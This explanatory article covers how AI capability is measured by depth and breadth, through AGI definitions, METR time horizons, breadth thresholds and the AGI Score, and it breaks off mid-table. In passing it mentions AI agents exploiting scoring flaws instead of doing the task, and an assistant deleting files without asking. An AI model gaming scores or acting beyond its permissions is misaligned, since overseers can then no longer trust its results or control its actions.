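# Depth and Breadth of AI Capability: How Good, at How Many Things, and What Follows for Risk

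## What depth and breadth of capability mean

The capability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system has two dimensions, depth and breadth. Depth, which many papers call performance, is how well the system does in an area such as chess or translation. Breadth, or generality, is how many areas the system handles at or above an acceptable level. Researchers use the two dimensions to compare systems, to define terms such as "artificial general intelligence", and to judge what kinds of harm each system could do.

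Stockfish, a chess program, has great depth and almost no breadth. In August 2014 it played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, then the fifth-highest-rated human player. Nakamura had the help of another chess program in two games and started a pawn ahead in the other two, and he lost both halves of the match. Stockfish has become far stronger since, but it still plays only chess and some close variants. OpenAI's chat assistant, ChatGPT, was close to the reverse in 2023. It could draft a letter, summarise a report, translate a recipe and write a short program, but it did most tasks no better than a passable beginner.

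The comparison raises two questions, how good a system is at a particular thing and how many things it can do acceptably. Which of the two programs is "more capable" depends on which question we choose or how we combine them.

### The four combinations

A system can be deep or shallow, and narrow or wide, which gives four combinations. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts well-known systems on both dimensions, using more levels of depth than the two here. Its examples cover three of the four combinations.

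| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| **Shallow** | SHRDLU (1971) | ChatGPT, as of 2023 |
| **Deep** | Stockfish, AlphaFold | None in 2023 |

SHRDLU followed typed English instructions for moving toy blocks in a simulated scene and could handle nothing outside it. AlphaFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence, and Morris and colleagues judged that it does so better than the world's top scientists. They had no example of a system that was both deep and broad. As of September 2023, they knew of no public system that matched even the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks. That judgement is out of date because AI systems have gained a great deal of depth since then, but no system is yet better than every human at a wide range of tasks.

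Real systems rarely fit in one cell. By the same ratings, the chat assistants of 2023 were already competent at short essays and simple code but still near the level of an unskilled person in mathematics and factual accuracy. A capability profile records these differences by listing a system's score in each area. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a profile of ten mental faculties, including memory, reasoning and social cognition, that compares each score with those of a broad sample of adults. If the profile is drawn as a bar chart, the height of each bar shows depth, and the number of bars above a chosen threshold shows breadth.

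### Basic terms

A task is a single piece of work whose result somebody can judge, such as finding the best move in a game position or translating a paragraph. An area is a group of related tasks counted as one unit, so the number of areas depends on where people draw the boundaries. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a system on it and compare the score with those of other systems or of people.

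Measuring breadth requires a threshold, which is the level of performance that counts as acceptable. A narrow system reaches it in one or a few areas, while a general-purpose system reaches it in a wide range. Most general-purpose systems are now built around a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A single model can attempt to answer questions, translate and program because all of these tasks can be done by producing suitable text.

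Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most tasks at least as well as a person. This definition sets a depth (at least a person's) and a breadth (most tasks), but doesn't specify which tasks or which people. Morris and colleagues compared nine definitions of AGI or similar concepts and found large differences. In OpenAI's charter, an AGI must be highly autonomous and do better than people at most of the work that has economic value. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan emphasized learning, so that an AGI could start without these skills if it could learn as broad a range of them as a human can.

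Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig put the most weight on breadth, arguing in 2023 that the leading language models already were AGIs because they could discuss a wide range of topics, work in several languages and take on new tasks from a few examples. Morris and colleagues replied that generality has to be measured alongside performance, since writing code or doing mathematics should not count until a model reliably gets it right. Both sides could accept every test score and still disagree, because they differ over how high to set the threshold.

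Superintelligence lies beyond AGI. In 2014, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it as an intellect that far exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain of interest, a definition quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026). Morris and colleagues set a slightly different bar, requiring a system to do a wide range of tasks better than any human can, by any margin. The idea goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 described an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpasses people in all intellectual activities. His forecast of an "intelligence explosion" depends on machine design being one of those activities, because such a machine could then design a better one.

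### How "general intelligence" joined the two, and how they came apart

The habit of treating depth and breadth as one quantity began with the study of people. In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported testing how finely children at a village school could distinguish stimuli to three senses. He compared the results with three people's assessments of the children's intelligence. All nine correlations between a sense and an assessment were positive, and they averaged 0.38, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one.

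Measurement errors lower such correlations, and Spearman corrected for them. He divided 0.38 by the square root of the product of the average correlation among the gradings (0.55) and the average correlation among the sense tests (0.25). The result, 0.38 / √(0.55 × 0.25), is about 1. What the sense tests had in common therefore seemed to be the same as what the gradings of intelligence had in common. Spearman concluded that one "fundamental Function", or group of functions, lies behind all branches of intellectual activity. He added that the law needed far more evidence before anyone accepted it as a general principle. Psychologists now call the common factor *g*.

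The general factor of intelligence, *g*, describes a tendency across a population for people who do well on one mental test to do well on others. Where that pattern holds, a single word can serve for being good at something and for being good at many things. A single person's results contain no such correlation, because it needs many people who differ from one another. A school of identical children would yield no *g*, however many things each child could do. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) makes this point and adds that testers drop the very easy questions, which would show whether someone can do a little of everything, because everybody solves them and they reveal no differences between people.

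Many psychologists interpret *g* as a general ability within each person that raises performance across tasks. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS*, a study of a standard adult intelligence test, describes this view as widely accepted but controversial. Even if it is right about people, it does not provide a way to measure how general any one person's abilities are, let alone a machine's.

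Computer scientists began with programs that had depth without breadth. In 1957 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw built the General Problem Solver to work on problems of any kind. It treated each problem as turning one expression into another using a set of permitted rules. At each step it compared the current expression with the goal and looked for a rule that would reduce the difference. In *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, written in 1986, John McCarthy judged that it failed as a general solver because problems do not in general take that form, and because most of the knowledge people use to solve them does not fit into rules for transforming expressions. He credited it with one lasting advance, which was to be the first system to separate the machinery of goals and subgoals from the subject matter.

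McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, chose generality as the theme of his Turing Award lecture in 1971. In a draft from that August, also titled *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (1971), he contrasted programs for particular activities, such as playing chess or proving theorems, with "a general artificial intelligence" able to take on any problem that a human can do. He never published the lecture, and in 1986 he wrote that the problem was almost as unsolved as ever. A small addition to the idea behind a program often meant rewriting the whole program, starting with the data structures. MYCIN, a medical program, could be useful for diagnosis, with many rules for inferring which bacterium was causing a patient's illness. But its formalism could not express the fact that bacteria are organisms that grow inside the body, so it had nothing to apply to a neighbouring question.

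The first known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). The paper warned that advanced AI and molecular manufacturing could destabilise relations between rival powers, for instance by automating weapons production. Gubrud defined artificial general intelligence as systems that match or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could replace human intelligence in nearly any phase of industrial or military operations. This definition included both human-level strength and human-level range.

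Shane Legg arrived at the same phrase independently. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001. Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers it being around 2002, when he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI" and asked friends for a less provocative one. Goertzel preferred Legg's suggestion to "strong AI", partly because the opposite of strong is weak, and "weak" was a poor description of Deep Blue, which was narrow but played very strong chess. He also liked the echo of Spearman's *g*, although *g* is a statistic about groups of people and the new term refers to a property of a single machine. Goertzel did not think any real system could be totally general, and at a 2010 conference he gave a formal definition of generality that separates it from the degree of intelligence.

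Bostrom's 2014 book, *Superintelligence*, made the contrast between narrow and general machines familiar to many more readers. He observed that bats interpret sonar better than people do, calculators are better at arithmetic, and chess programs are better at chess. He held that the profound issues arise only with machines that have enough general intelligence to replace humans in all areas. Bostrom also described progress as passing a human baseline of general ability, which again puts all systems on a single scale. The usual scale, from narrow AI through AGI to superintelligence, measures different things at different points, because the step from narrow AI to AGI is mostly a gain in breadth and the step to superintelligence is mostly a gain in depth.

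Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to any such ranking. A chess program could not find its way to city hall, and a self-driving car could not submit a legal chess move, even with the board in full view of its cameras. Ranking the two on a single scale of intelligence requires deciding how much each kind of task matters, and a different, about equally plausible choice of weights can produce a very different order. This objection is persuasive for systems with different strengths, but less so when one system does at least as well as another in every area, because it then ranks at least as high under any positive weights.

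Hernández-Orallo and colleagues proposed separate measures of capability and generality. They noted that people can easily imagine a savant that is brilliant at a small set of tasks, but less easily a generic assistant that can do only simple tasks, though a wide range of them. They measure generality by how consistently a system solves tasks below a given level of difficulty, rather than by how many areas it covers. This property is better called evenness. Two years later, Morris and colleagues classified systems by depth and breadth, defining breadth as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level.

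### Autonomy, propensity and access

Depth and breadth do not cover how much a system acts without human involvement, what it tends to do, or what its users and developers let it access. Any of these can change a system's risk even if its depth and breadth stay the same.

Autonomy is the share of the work that a system does without human direction. Morris and colleagues describe six levels, from a person doing everything unaided to an AI agent acting entirely on its own. In between, the system may be a tool for small chores or a consultant that contributes only when asked. A fully self-driving car would be narrow but highly autonomous, while a language model with enormous breadth may do nothing until somebody types a question. Greater capability makes higher autonomy possible, but designers and users still choose the level and may prefer a low one. Capability and autonomy are not completely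 separate, since a system needs certain skills to work well alone, such as knowing when to ask for help. Autonomy often affects risk by changing whether anyone sees an error in time. A translator who checks a machine's draft of a medicine label can catch a wrong dose before it reaches patients, but that check is lost if the program sends its drafts straight to the printer.

Propensity is what a system tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. Burnell and colleagues give as examples its willingness to take risks, its usual ways of solving problems and how well it aligns with human values. Two assistants might score the same on every capability benchmark, yet one asks before deleting a file and the other deletes it without asking. To detect such differences, evaluators have to observe how each assistant behaves when it can choose between several actions, in conditions close to real use.

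Access, meaning the tools, data and permissions that people give a system, is hard to separate from capability because some kinds of access change test scores. Modern systems combine a model with instructions, software tools and sometimes other AI systems, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the whole combination. They concede that, awkwardly, the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Poor access can also hide skill. Morris and colleagues rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as expert in principle but perhaps only competent in practice, because most people could not write the prompts that produced its best work.

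Other permissions change what a system's output can affect without changing its skill. An assistant that can only read a company's accounts may misreport a balance. If it is also allowed to make payments, it can empty the account, even though it is no better at bookkeeping.

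## Depth: how well a system performs in one area

Depth has no natural unit, and no common scale covers chess strength, translation quality and skill at predicting protein shapes. Evaluators use four main measures: a system's rank among people, its distance from the best possible result, the difficulty of the hardest tasks it solves, and the length of the tasks it completes. Each can rank systems roughly, but measuring the gaps between them is harder. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, contrasts this with temperature, where each extra degree Celsius is an equal increase. One more point on a benchmark may reflect a tiny gain in ability or a very large one.

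### Rank among people

A system's rank is the share of a comparison group that it outperforms. This measure is easy to understand and works for tasks as different as drawing and algebra, but it depends heavily on who is in the group. Suppose a program translates Spanish contracts into English about as well as an average bilingual adult. It might outperform 98% of all adults, because most cannot read Spanish, but only 50% of bilingual adults and 5% of professional legal translators.

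Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education and do the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. They want the sample to cover the full range of human ability and include skills that people usually develop through schooling. Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so they would compare a program's English writing with that of literate, fluent adults. A system that reaches the median of this group is "Competent", one at the 90th percentile is "Expert", and one that outperforms everybody is "Superhuman". In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) consider comparison with experts especially valuable for skills that affect safety or the economy. For example, the danger from a hacking program depends more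 on how it compares with expert programmers than on how it compares with people who have never written code.

The "Expert" rating of DALL-E 2 shows how easily the comparison group can shift. Morris and colleagues chose it because the program's pictures are better than most people can draw, although the paper's own rule calls for a comparison with people who are skilled at drawing. Errors such as illegible text and hands with the wrong number of fingers kept the program from a higher rating. The rating also depends on who is using the program. Morris and colleagues suggested that it might be only "Competent" in ordinary use, citing user studies and online marketplaces where skilled users sold prompts to others.

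Once a system beats everyone, its rank among people can't show further improvement. AlphaFold already has the top rating, "Superhuman", for predicting protein structures, so a new version with half as many errors would have the same rank. The top of the human range is also hard to locate. Burnell and colleagues use the 99th percentile as their top standard because the uncertainty around the highest score in a sample is difficult to quantify.

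### Distance from the best possible result

When a task has a known best possible result, researchers can measure depth without comparing the system to people. For example, they can track AlphaFold's remaining errors by comparing its predicted protein structures with ones determined by experiment, even though no scientist can predict structures as well. For other tasks, the best result is unknown or doesn't exist. Computers have worked out perfect play only for chess positions with very few pieces, so nobody knows how far Stockfish is from perfect play over a whole game, and a translation or a painting has no single best version.

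Distance and rank can give very different pictures of the same progress. Morris, Altman and colleagues work through the scores of two older Google models on two tests. AIME 2025 is a 15-question American mathematics contest for strong secondary-school students, and ARC-AGI-1 is a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. They convert each score into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the human average:

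z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

In the contest, people averaged 6.24 correct answers with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 13.2, so its z-score was (13.2 − 6.24) / 3.5, or 1.99. The percentiles below assume that human scores follow a normal distribution.

| Test | Model | Share of full marks | z-score | Approximate percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
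| AIME 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 1.99 | 98th |
| AIME 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 95% | 2.29 | 99th |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41% | −1.02 | 15th |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 0.47 | 68th |

From one model to the next, the share of marks lost fell by about 58% in both tests, from 12% to 5% in the contest and from 59% to 25% in the puzzles. Yet the newer model ranked about one percentile point higher among human participants in the contest and more than fifty points higher in the puzzles. A perfect contest paper would give a z-score of only 2.5, so later models have almost no room to rise. The human groups also differ, since the contest admits only students who did well in earlier rounds, while the puzzle scores come from people in general.

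A test score does not show how difficult the test was. Scoring 95% on an easy test may take less skill than scoring 40% on a difficult one.

### Difficulty of the hardest tasks solved

Evaluators can instead order tasks by difficulty and look for the hardest ones a system solves. A task's difficulty for people, the obvious measure, often doesn't match its difficulty for machines. Most adults would solve few of the contest questions, whereas people averaged 64% on the visual puzzles. But Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better on the contest questions than on the puzzles.

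Item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing, avoids this problem by estimating difficulty from the results. It assigns a difficulty to each task and an ability to each system, and the predicted chance of success depends on the gap between the two. A task that only the strongest systems solve gets a high difficulty, even if a child could do it. But the numbers have no everyday meaning, and they can change when evaluators add systems or tasks.

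A report of the hardest task a system has completed can also be misleading if it omits the number of attempts. One correct answer in a thousand tries may be luck, and it does not show whether the system can do easier tasks.

### Length of task completed

METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

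1. METR collects tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks against the clock. METR usually sets a task's length at the geometric mean of the successful times, an average that a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary mean. For some tasks it has no reliable times and uses expert estimates or times from quality checks.
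3. The AI system makes six separate attempts at each task. Reviewers look for runs in which it exploited a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve can be written as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for people, h is the 50% horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 1/2.

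A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the system works. AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The people METR timed had little background in each task, much like a new hire, so an experienced employee may do things in two hours that a system with a two-hour horizon cannot. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because many people or many copies of the system could divide them up.

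*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about one hour. The paper found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. METR (January 2026) had put the doubling time over 2019 to 2025 at about seven months.

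The exact horizons are much less certain than they look. A separate January note from METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Opus 4.6 had solved nearly all the tasks, so there were too few failures to estimate precisely the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. By May, METR was warning that its existing tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The harder tasks in the November tests help address this problem.

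The small number of tasks is another weakness. *How to game the METR plot* points out that leading models' horizons in 2025 fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The growth rate seems more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%.

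A steady doubling time does not imply steady gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

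### Horizons in other areas and in real work

METR's headline figures apply to software and closely related work. Its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) used existing benchmarks to estimate horizons in other areas. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons themselves differed greatly in length. In mid-2025 the best models had broadly similar horizons in software, contest mathematics and science questions, but their horizons for operating ordinary computer programs through the screen were roughly a hundred times shorter. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude, so a single horizon for "AI" would be meaningless.

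Real jobs also differ from test tasks in the same area because they often depend on other people and on goals that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared figures from inside OpenAI and Google with estimates based on METR's chart. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. These ratios are uncertain because Naam extrapolated the longer horizons from an index of benchmark scores, and some of the companies' requests may have been impossible for anyone.

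*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a gap. The research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees, not even the two that led its capability index.

### Reliability

At its 50% horizon, a system fails half the time, which is too often for many uses. If a job has ten independent steps that must all succeed, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 90% of such jobs, while one that gets each step right half the time finishes about one in a thousand.

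Horizons shrink when evaluators require a higher success rate. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for OpenAI's GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. Fitting the formula above to these two points gives b ≈ 0.81, which implies a horizon of about 9 minutes at 90% and half a minute at 99%.

The 99% figure is only an illustration, since it extends the curve far beyond the two points. METR does not publish 99% horizons because they would require many more tasks, all very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. It found very similar trends at 50% and 80% reliability and expects the same at higher levels. If that holds, systems will reach a given horizon later at higher reliability levels. At the doubling time reported in November 2026, an 80% horizon of 25 minutes would take about nine months to reach 2 hours 17 minutes.

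Users can sometimes make up for low reliability by trying again, as long as someone can recognise a correct answer. If each attempt has an independent 50% chance of success, seven attempts give a better than 99% chance of at least one correct answer. But on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest, so retrying would help mainly with the mixed group.

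### Why the area has to come first

To use any of the four yardsticks, somebody must first decide what counts as the area. "Mathematics" includes routine calculation, contest problems and writing proofs, and a system can be good at one without being good at the others. Suppose one program scores 95, 95 and 20 on these three skills, while another scores 70 on each. If a test weights the skills equally, both programs average 70 and are equally deep in mathematics. The first program's average rises to about 76 if contest problems get double weight, and falls to about 58 if proofs do. The second program's average stays at 70, so which program is better on the test depends on the weights.

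In AI research, too, an average over coding and evaluation design would hide models' strength in the first and weakness in the second. In their November tests, Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested on coding and optimisation. But METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The newest models had improved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task.

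Dividing areas more finely reveals such differences but makes the results harder to use. Morris, Altman and colleagues note that theories of human cognition offer about ten to twenty broad categories, few enough for a short summary, while one European list of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. The right level of detail depends on the decision. Someone choosing a program to write proofs needs to know the first program's score of 20, because its average of 70 would mislead them.

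## Breadth: how many areas a system handles well enough

Breadth can be written as a count. If a system's score in area i is sᵢ and the threshold is θ, its breadth is

B(θ) = the number of areas in which sᵢ ≥ θ

The definition needs a threshold because many programs can attempt far more than they can do well. *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (Uuk, Gutierrez and Tamkin, 2023) gives the example of a rudimentary autocomplete program, which could in principle write the rest of a complex report, but would do it poorly.

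Three hypothetical systems show how much the threshold matters. Each has a score in the same ten areas, given as a percentile among adults who have the relevant skill. A score of 50 matches the median of these adults, and 100 means better than all of them.

| System | Scores | Areas passed at 15 | Areas passed at 50 | Areas passed at 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Specialist | 100 in one area, 5 in nine | 1 | 1 | 1 |
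| The Generalist | 55 in all ten | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| The Uneven System | 95 in five areas, 20 in five | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At a threshold of 50, the Generalist has twice the breadth of the Uneven System. At 90, the Generalist passes in no areas and ranks last, behind even the Specialist. Above 95, the Specialist is the broadest of the three because it still passes in one area and the other two pass in none.

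The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do and who else could do the work. A traveller with no interpreter may find a translation at the 15th percentile useful, but a hospital that wants to replace its expert translators needs something closer to the 90th.

A count can also jump when nothing important has changed. Raising the threshold from 55 to 56 cuts the Generalist's breadth from ten to zero, though a one-point difference could easily be a measurement error. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) warns that small changes near a threshold are hard to handle and that developers might exploit them. With a threshold of 50, for example, a developer could raise five areas from 48 to 51 and report five more areas, while a rival that improved from 60 to 95 in the same areas would report no increase. Giving the count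 at several thresholds, as in the table, makes this harder to hide. Even then, the count differs from evenness and from indices of jaggedness, which describe how a system's successes and failures are distributed.

### Dividing the work into areas

The ten areas in the example are assumed to be separate and equally important. Real work has no such natural divisions, and published lists divide it in very different ways. O\*NET, a United States database of occupations, has several levels of detail, described in *Working with AI* (2025). ESCO, the European Union's classification of skills and occupations, has 13,890 distinct skills in the version used in *Contrastive Bi-Encoder Models for Multi-Label Skill Extraction* (2026). The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence has a much shorter list, with a single general factor at the top, broad mental abilities below it, and more than 70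 narrow abilities below those.

| List | Unit | Number of units |
|---|---|---|
| Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory | Broad abilities | 10 |
| O\*NET | Generalized work activities | 41 |
| O\*NET | Intermediate work activities | 332 |
| O\*NET | Detailed work activities | About 2,000 |
| O\*NET | Tasks within particular jobs | About 19,000 |
| ESCO | Skills | 13,890 |

Researchers also regroup these lists to suit their purposes. *Where can AI be used?* (2026) arranges the work in O\*NET as a tree, with three activities near the top (acting on information, on physical objects, and with other people or organisations) and 15,989 near the bottom. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) sorts O\*NET's task statements into 18 activities, such as coordination. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) keeps only 8,229 skills and competences from ESCO, each essential to some occupation. It leaves out bodies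 of knowledge because it studies what people can hand over to an AI agent, and they can't hand over a body of knowledge.

These choices can change a system's breadth even if the system stays the same. Suppose a shorter list merges the example's ten areas into five, and the score in each merged area is the average of the two old scores. If every merged area combines one of the Uneven System's strengths with one of its weaknesses, the system scores (95 + 20) / 2 = 57.5 in all five. At a threshold of 50, it passes half the areas on the original list and all of them on the shorter one. If the list instead merges the five strengths into one area and leaves the weaknesses separate, the system passes only one area in six.

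A longer list can make a narrow system look broad. If it splits the Specialist's one strong area into eleven, the Specialist passes 11 areas out of 20. The splits may also be nearly meaningless. Uuk and colleagues note that O\*NET's task statements separate "recommending" economic policies from "advising" on them, so a program that learned to do one would probably be credited with both. They recommend a list whose entries overlap little and are abstract enough to be meaningful but concrete enough to apply.

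Burden and colleagues suggest that it need not matter whether areas are broad domains or specific problem types, as long as the meaning of "a wide range" changes to match. A regulator could require three domains from a short list or three hundred problems from a long one. This works when the short list keeps strengths and weaknesses in separate areas, but not in the example above, where the Generalist and the Uneven System both pass all five merged areas and no required number of areas could distinguish them.

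### Weighting the areas

Counting areas gives each the same weight. At a threshold of 50, the Uneven System can do 80% of an office's work if its five strong areas take up 80% of working hours, but only 20% if they take up 20%. The Generalist can do all of the work in either case.

*Working with AI* combines O\*NET with employment figures to estimate how often American workers perform each activity. Weights based on these estimates suit questions about jobs but would be a poor guide to danger, because very few people design viruses or break into power grids at work. By contrast, *The Delegation Divide* gives every essential skill in an occupational group the same weight, so a skill that workers use daily counts the same as one they use twice a year.

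Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale of intelligence because of this freedom of choice. They object even to an elaborate scoring model that sharply lowers the total for failure at anything important. In their view, a system is more general the more kinds of goals it can reach and the more kinds of settings it can work in, so generality comes in degrees, with no sharp line between narrow and general systems.

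They expect AI to be a "strange intelligence", with a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unfamiliar to people. If so, a test of one ability is poor evidence about the others. People who score high on an IQ test tend to have certain other abilities, but a language model with a high score may lack them. A system that makes one absurd mistake may still have broad ability, just as people do even though optical illusions fool them.

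The argument rules out a single weighting that is correct for every purpose, but a weighting can still suit a particular purpose. A company that knows which tasks it needs done can weight them by cost or frequency and compare systems on that basis. The ranking would be useful to the company, but it would not show which system is more intelligent.

### Whether any list can cover everything

In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to treating any finite set of tests as a measure of general ability. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a 1974 *Sesame Street* book. The museum supposedly shows everything in the whole wide world. It has a room for carrots, a room for things you find on a wall, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

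Their main examples are ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, and GLUE, a set of English language tests. Many researchers treated high scores on these as progress towards general vision or general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that every test set is specific, finite and tied to a context, and that designers often choose tasks because the data are easy to get. They would expect the designers of a true test of general cognitive ability to choose tasks systematically or on the basis of a theory of that ability.

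Adding more benchmarks does not necessarily fill the gaps. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 generalized work activities. The benchmarks covered 24 of the activities, and the other 17 were physical or managerial. Some of the matches are also weak. One of the two benchmarks for developing objectives and strategies is an exam for lawyers. The 21 benchmarks for assisting and caring for others include a French version of a general-knowledge test, which does not measure whether a system can care for anyone.

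The objection is strong against a claim that a system can do "everything", but much weaker against a count that lists the areas it covers. A result such as "five of these ten areas" is definite, and readers can judge whether those ten areas matter to them.

Lists of job skills have another gap when applied to AI systems. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) observes that O\*NET's skills emphasise what distinguishes one adult from another and give less weight to abilities that all adults share but an AI system may lack. One such ability is remembering yesterday's meeting, which an accountant needs but a job advertisement would not list.

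### The AGI Score

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) lists these basic abilities among others. It defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and it takes ten domains from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Each domain is worth 10 percentage points, and a total of 100% would mean AGI. The paper divides each domain's points among narrower abilities. In on-the-spot reasoning, for example, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other minds 2 each, and planning and adaptation 1 each.

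| Domain | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2% | 4% |
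| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently and accurately | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and generating images and video | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Doing simple mental tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The totals describe two older models, not the strongest systems of late 2026. They also add up partial marks instead of counting the domains above a threshold. With a threshold of half marks, GPT-4 passes in two domains and GPT-5 in five. With a threshold of nine marks out of ten, GPT-4 passes in none and GPT-5 in three. If any mark above zero is enough, GPT-4 passes in six and GPT-5 in nine.

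A system can score at most 10% in each domain, which is the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already has full marks in mathematics, so a later model that proves new theorems cannot score higher there or use its mathematical strength to make up for a weak memory. The score therefore measures how much of the ordinary human range a system covers, but not how far it exceeds that range.

The total still depends on the weights. Doubling the weight of knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics raises GPT-5's total from 57% to about 66%, and leaving out memory storage raises it from 57% to about 63%. Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to favour breadth, but accept that other choices could be reasonable. They also warn that the total can mislead, because a system could score 90% with no long-term memory storage, a kind of amnesia. They therefore recommend reporting the scores in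 all ten domains alongside the total.

Other researchers have drawn shorter lists from the same theory. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reduces it to five domains and calls the average score across them "generality". Burden and colleagues start with 14 abilities, partly inspired by the theory, and keep four: attention and search; comprehension and expression; conceptualisation, learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning. They say a different selection might be defensible. They drop memory, so GPT-5's most striking weakness in the table above would have no score of its own.

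### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also use ten categories, but they divide the mind differently. Eight are basic building blocks. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that require a system to use several faculties together.

| Faculty | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Perception | Extracting and processing sensory information |
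| Generation | Producing speech, text, movements and computer actions |
| Attention | Focusing on particular stimuli, thoughts or demands |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills from experience or teaching |
| Memory | Storing and retrieving information over time |
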